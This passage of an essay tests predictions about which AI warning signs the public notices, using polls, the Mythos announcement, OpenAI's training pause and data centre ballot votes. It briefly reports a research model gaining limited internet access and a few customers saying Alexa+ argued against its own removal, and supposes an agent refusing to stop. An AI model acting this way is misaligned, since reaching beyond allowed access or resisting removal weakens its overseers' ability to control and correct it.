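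The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill met this definition and ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed an oil pollution law the following year. School shootings also draw intense attention but rarely change policy, partly because opposing groups compete to define the problem.

ChatGPT's release meets most of the definition. It was sudden and suggested future harm, and officials could try the program on the same day as everyone else, whereas GPT-3 had reached developers long before most of the public knew about it. But the possible harm had no particular location and could affect almost any occupation. The 2019 revelations about voice recordings fit the definition better, because the harm fell on a clear group, the owners of the devices. Those revelations led to new privacy settings, but ChatGPT caused much wider alarm. How well an event fits the definition is therefore a poor guide to how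 large the reaction will be.

Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract, so the theory is more useful for explaining past reactions than for forecasting new ones. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event often has little effect and that policy tends to change as experience accumulates.

DeLeo and colleagues also question the emphasis on suddenness. The COVID-19 pandemic was neither sudden nor confined to one place, yet it dominated news coverage and the work of Congress. They therefore suggest classifying crises by how fast the evidence builds up and how long the effects last. Avian flu spread slowly for years, which gave officials time to reorganise emergency health services and change the law on vaccines. Governments can evidently respond to a slow danger if someone is tracking the number of cases.

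### Seven predictions

These theories and the contrast between voice assistants and chat models suggest that people should notice a warning sign when:

- they can see it for themselves, as they could with ChatGPT but not GPT-3
- it affects their work or family
- it looks like a machine acting on its own will, as Sydney's messages did, and not like a malfunction
- it is sudden, like most of Birkland's disasters

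They should tend to miss a sign when:

- it develops gradually
- it takes technical knowledge to understand
- it appears inside a familiar product, such as a smart speaker

One earlier case already counts against the prediction about will. LaMDA appeared to fear death, and general concern did not change.

### Events since 2023

Surveys of overall concern give little support to the idea that people respond to AI's growing ability itself. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. Chatbot use grew considerably in those years, so many more people could see for themselves what the systems did.

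Claude Mythos Preview was a sudden warning sign. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because its hacking ability had leapt, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

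Pew's figure rose only from 50% in 2025 to 52% two months after a company announced that it was withholding its own product because it was dangerous. If the two samples were about the same size, a difference of up to 2.3 points could be due to chance. The survey could have missed a small or brief reaction, but not a jump like the one in 2023.

The predictions also conflict in the case of Mythos. It was sudden, which should have made people notice it, but it was also technical and unavailable to the public, which should have made them miss it. Researchers can explain either result unless they decide beforehand which feature matters more.

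OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was closer to a story about a machine with a will of its own. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pew Research Center's latest survey was in June, so it can't show how people reacted. The polling group AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October, but majorities had already told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly.

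The public reacted most clearly to data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

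People can see a data centre from the road, and they pay their own electricity bills. The votes therefore support the predictions about visible signs and effects on the household. They are weaker evidence of alarm about AI, because a warehouse that used as much power and water might have met the same opposition. The votes were also held in places where opponents were already organised, so the results don't represent the whole country.

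The votes partly support Yudkowsky's forecast that public anxiety would focus on lesser dangers, although higher electricity bills matter to the people who pay them. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 commentary in Transformer, similarly argues that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

The table sets each prediction against what happened.

| Prediction | Evidence from 2023 to 2026 | Result |
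|---|---|---|
| People notice what they can see for themselves | Voters opposed data centres, but wider chatbot use did not raise overall concern | Mixed |
| People notice effects on work or family | More adults expected AI to reduce jobs (64% in 2024, 71% in 2026), and data centre opponents cited household bills | Supported |
| People notice apparent will | AI agents spread, and a few customers said Alexa+ argued against its own removal, but overall concern stayed level | **Failed so far** |
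| People notice sudden signs | Overall concern barely moved after the Mythos announcement | **Failed** |
| People miss gradual change | Overall concern stayed level as AI improved, but worry about jobs grew | Mixed |
| People miss technical signs | Overall concern barely moved after the Mythos announcement | Supported |
| People miss change in familiar products | Alexa+ mostly caused annoyance, but as many people had concerns about Alexa as about ChatGPT | Mixed |

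The prediction about work and family was the most accurate, mainly because worry about jobs grew. Apparent will predicted public alarm less well than the Corion experiments would suggest, perhaps because most agents do what their users ask. An agent that publicly refused to stop would be a fairer test of whether apparent will causes alarm.

### Failures that people notice and miss

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) tests the prediction about visible signs more directly. The researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States about chatbot failures. They wrote 24 scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, covering 12 types of failure, and eight specialists checked which type each scenario showed. Participants imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that their opinion of a real product would not influence their answers.

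The scenarios were ordinary. In one, the user asks Waso for trivia questions about African countries, and in another, the user asks for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy. Others involve legal or veterinary advice. Each participant considered a randomly assigned scenario.

Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a company designs or releases a system, such as improper collection and use of data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use a chatbot well without knowing about potentially harmful ways companies develop it.

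Owners noticed at once when Alexa misheard them, but many learned only from the press that workers were listening to recordings. This suggests that using a product may not be enough for people to notice its more serious problems. A user can spot a chatbot's wrong answer, but can't see how a company tests a model or whether it monitors the model during training. People could learn from OpenAI's own account about the internet access that led to its pause, but not from using its chatbot.

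The survey measured whether people recognised types of failure, not whether the failures alarmed them. Invented facts are probably the best-known failure of chatbots, and many users treat them as a nuisance. Most of the failures it covered were everyday ones, so the results may not apply to signs of a catastrophe.

Another study that Li and colleagues review complicates the prediction about personal effects. People knew about the risks that text-to-image programs pose to society, such as job losses, but overlooked risks to themselves, including legal trouble over copyright. People may notice a warning sign only if it affects them in a way they already understand, as a lost job or a higher bill does.

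### Objections to the test

The test covers few events, and several of them overlapped. Two of the seven predictions succeeded, two failed and three had mixed results, which is no better than guessing might do. The successes and failures also rest partly on the same evidence. For example, the reaction to Mythos supports one prediction and counts against another.

Hindsight is also a problem, because the predictions come from cases whose outcomes were already known, as were most of the outcomes used to test them. Someone who knows that voters rejected data centres can easily describe them as visible and close to home, but could have called them gradual and familiar if the votes had gone the other way. Yudkowsky warned that people looking back on the history of technology see only the signs that turned out to matter. For a stronger test, researchers could ask one group to rate new events for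 visibility, suddenness and the other features as soon as they happen, and poll a different group before and after the events.

The concerned group in Pew's surveys had room to grow, since 37% of adults in 2026 were equally concerned and excited and another 9% were more excited. The flat line is therefore good evidence that few people changed sides. But it is poor evidence that nobody became more afraid, because Pew's question doesn't measure strength of feeling. People who were already more concerned than excited could have grown more worried without changing their answer, and so could people who became both more excited and more concerned.

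The most important objection is that alarm may say little about actual danger. How much it should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more often people become alarmed when a danger is real:

odds of danger after alarm = odds before × P(alarm | danger) / P(alarm | no danger)

If people react mainly to what is visible and affects their household, they may be about as likely to react to a harmless development as to a dangerous one. The ratio of those two probabilities is then close to 1, and an observer can learn little about the danger from public alarm or calm. Alexa's unprompted laughter, for example, unsettled people but was not a sign of danger.

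Missed alarms are harder to identify because nobody yet knows which of the signs since 2023 were important. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant chance that AGI would arrive with few signs visible to outsiders, as the atomic bomb did. Most people first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and they had not been alarmed earlier because the project was secret.
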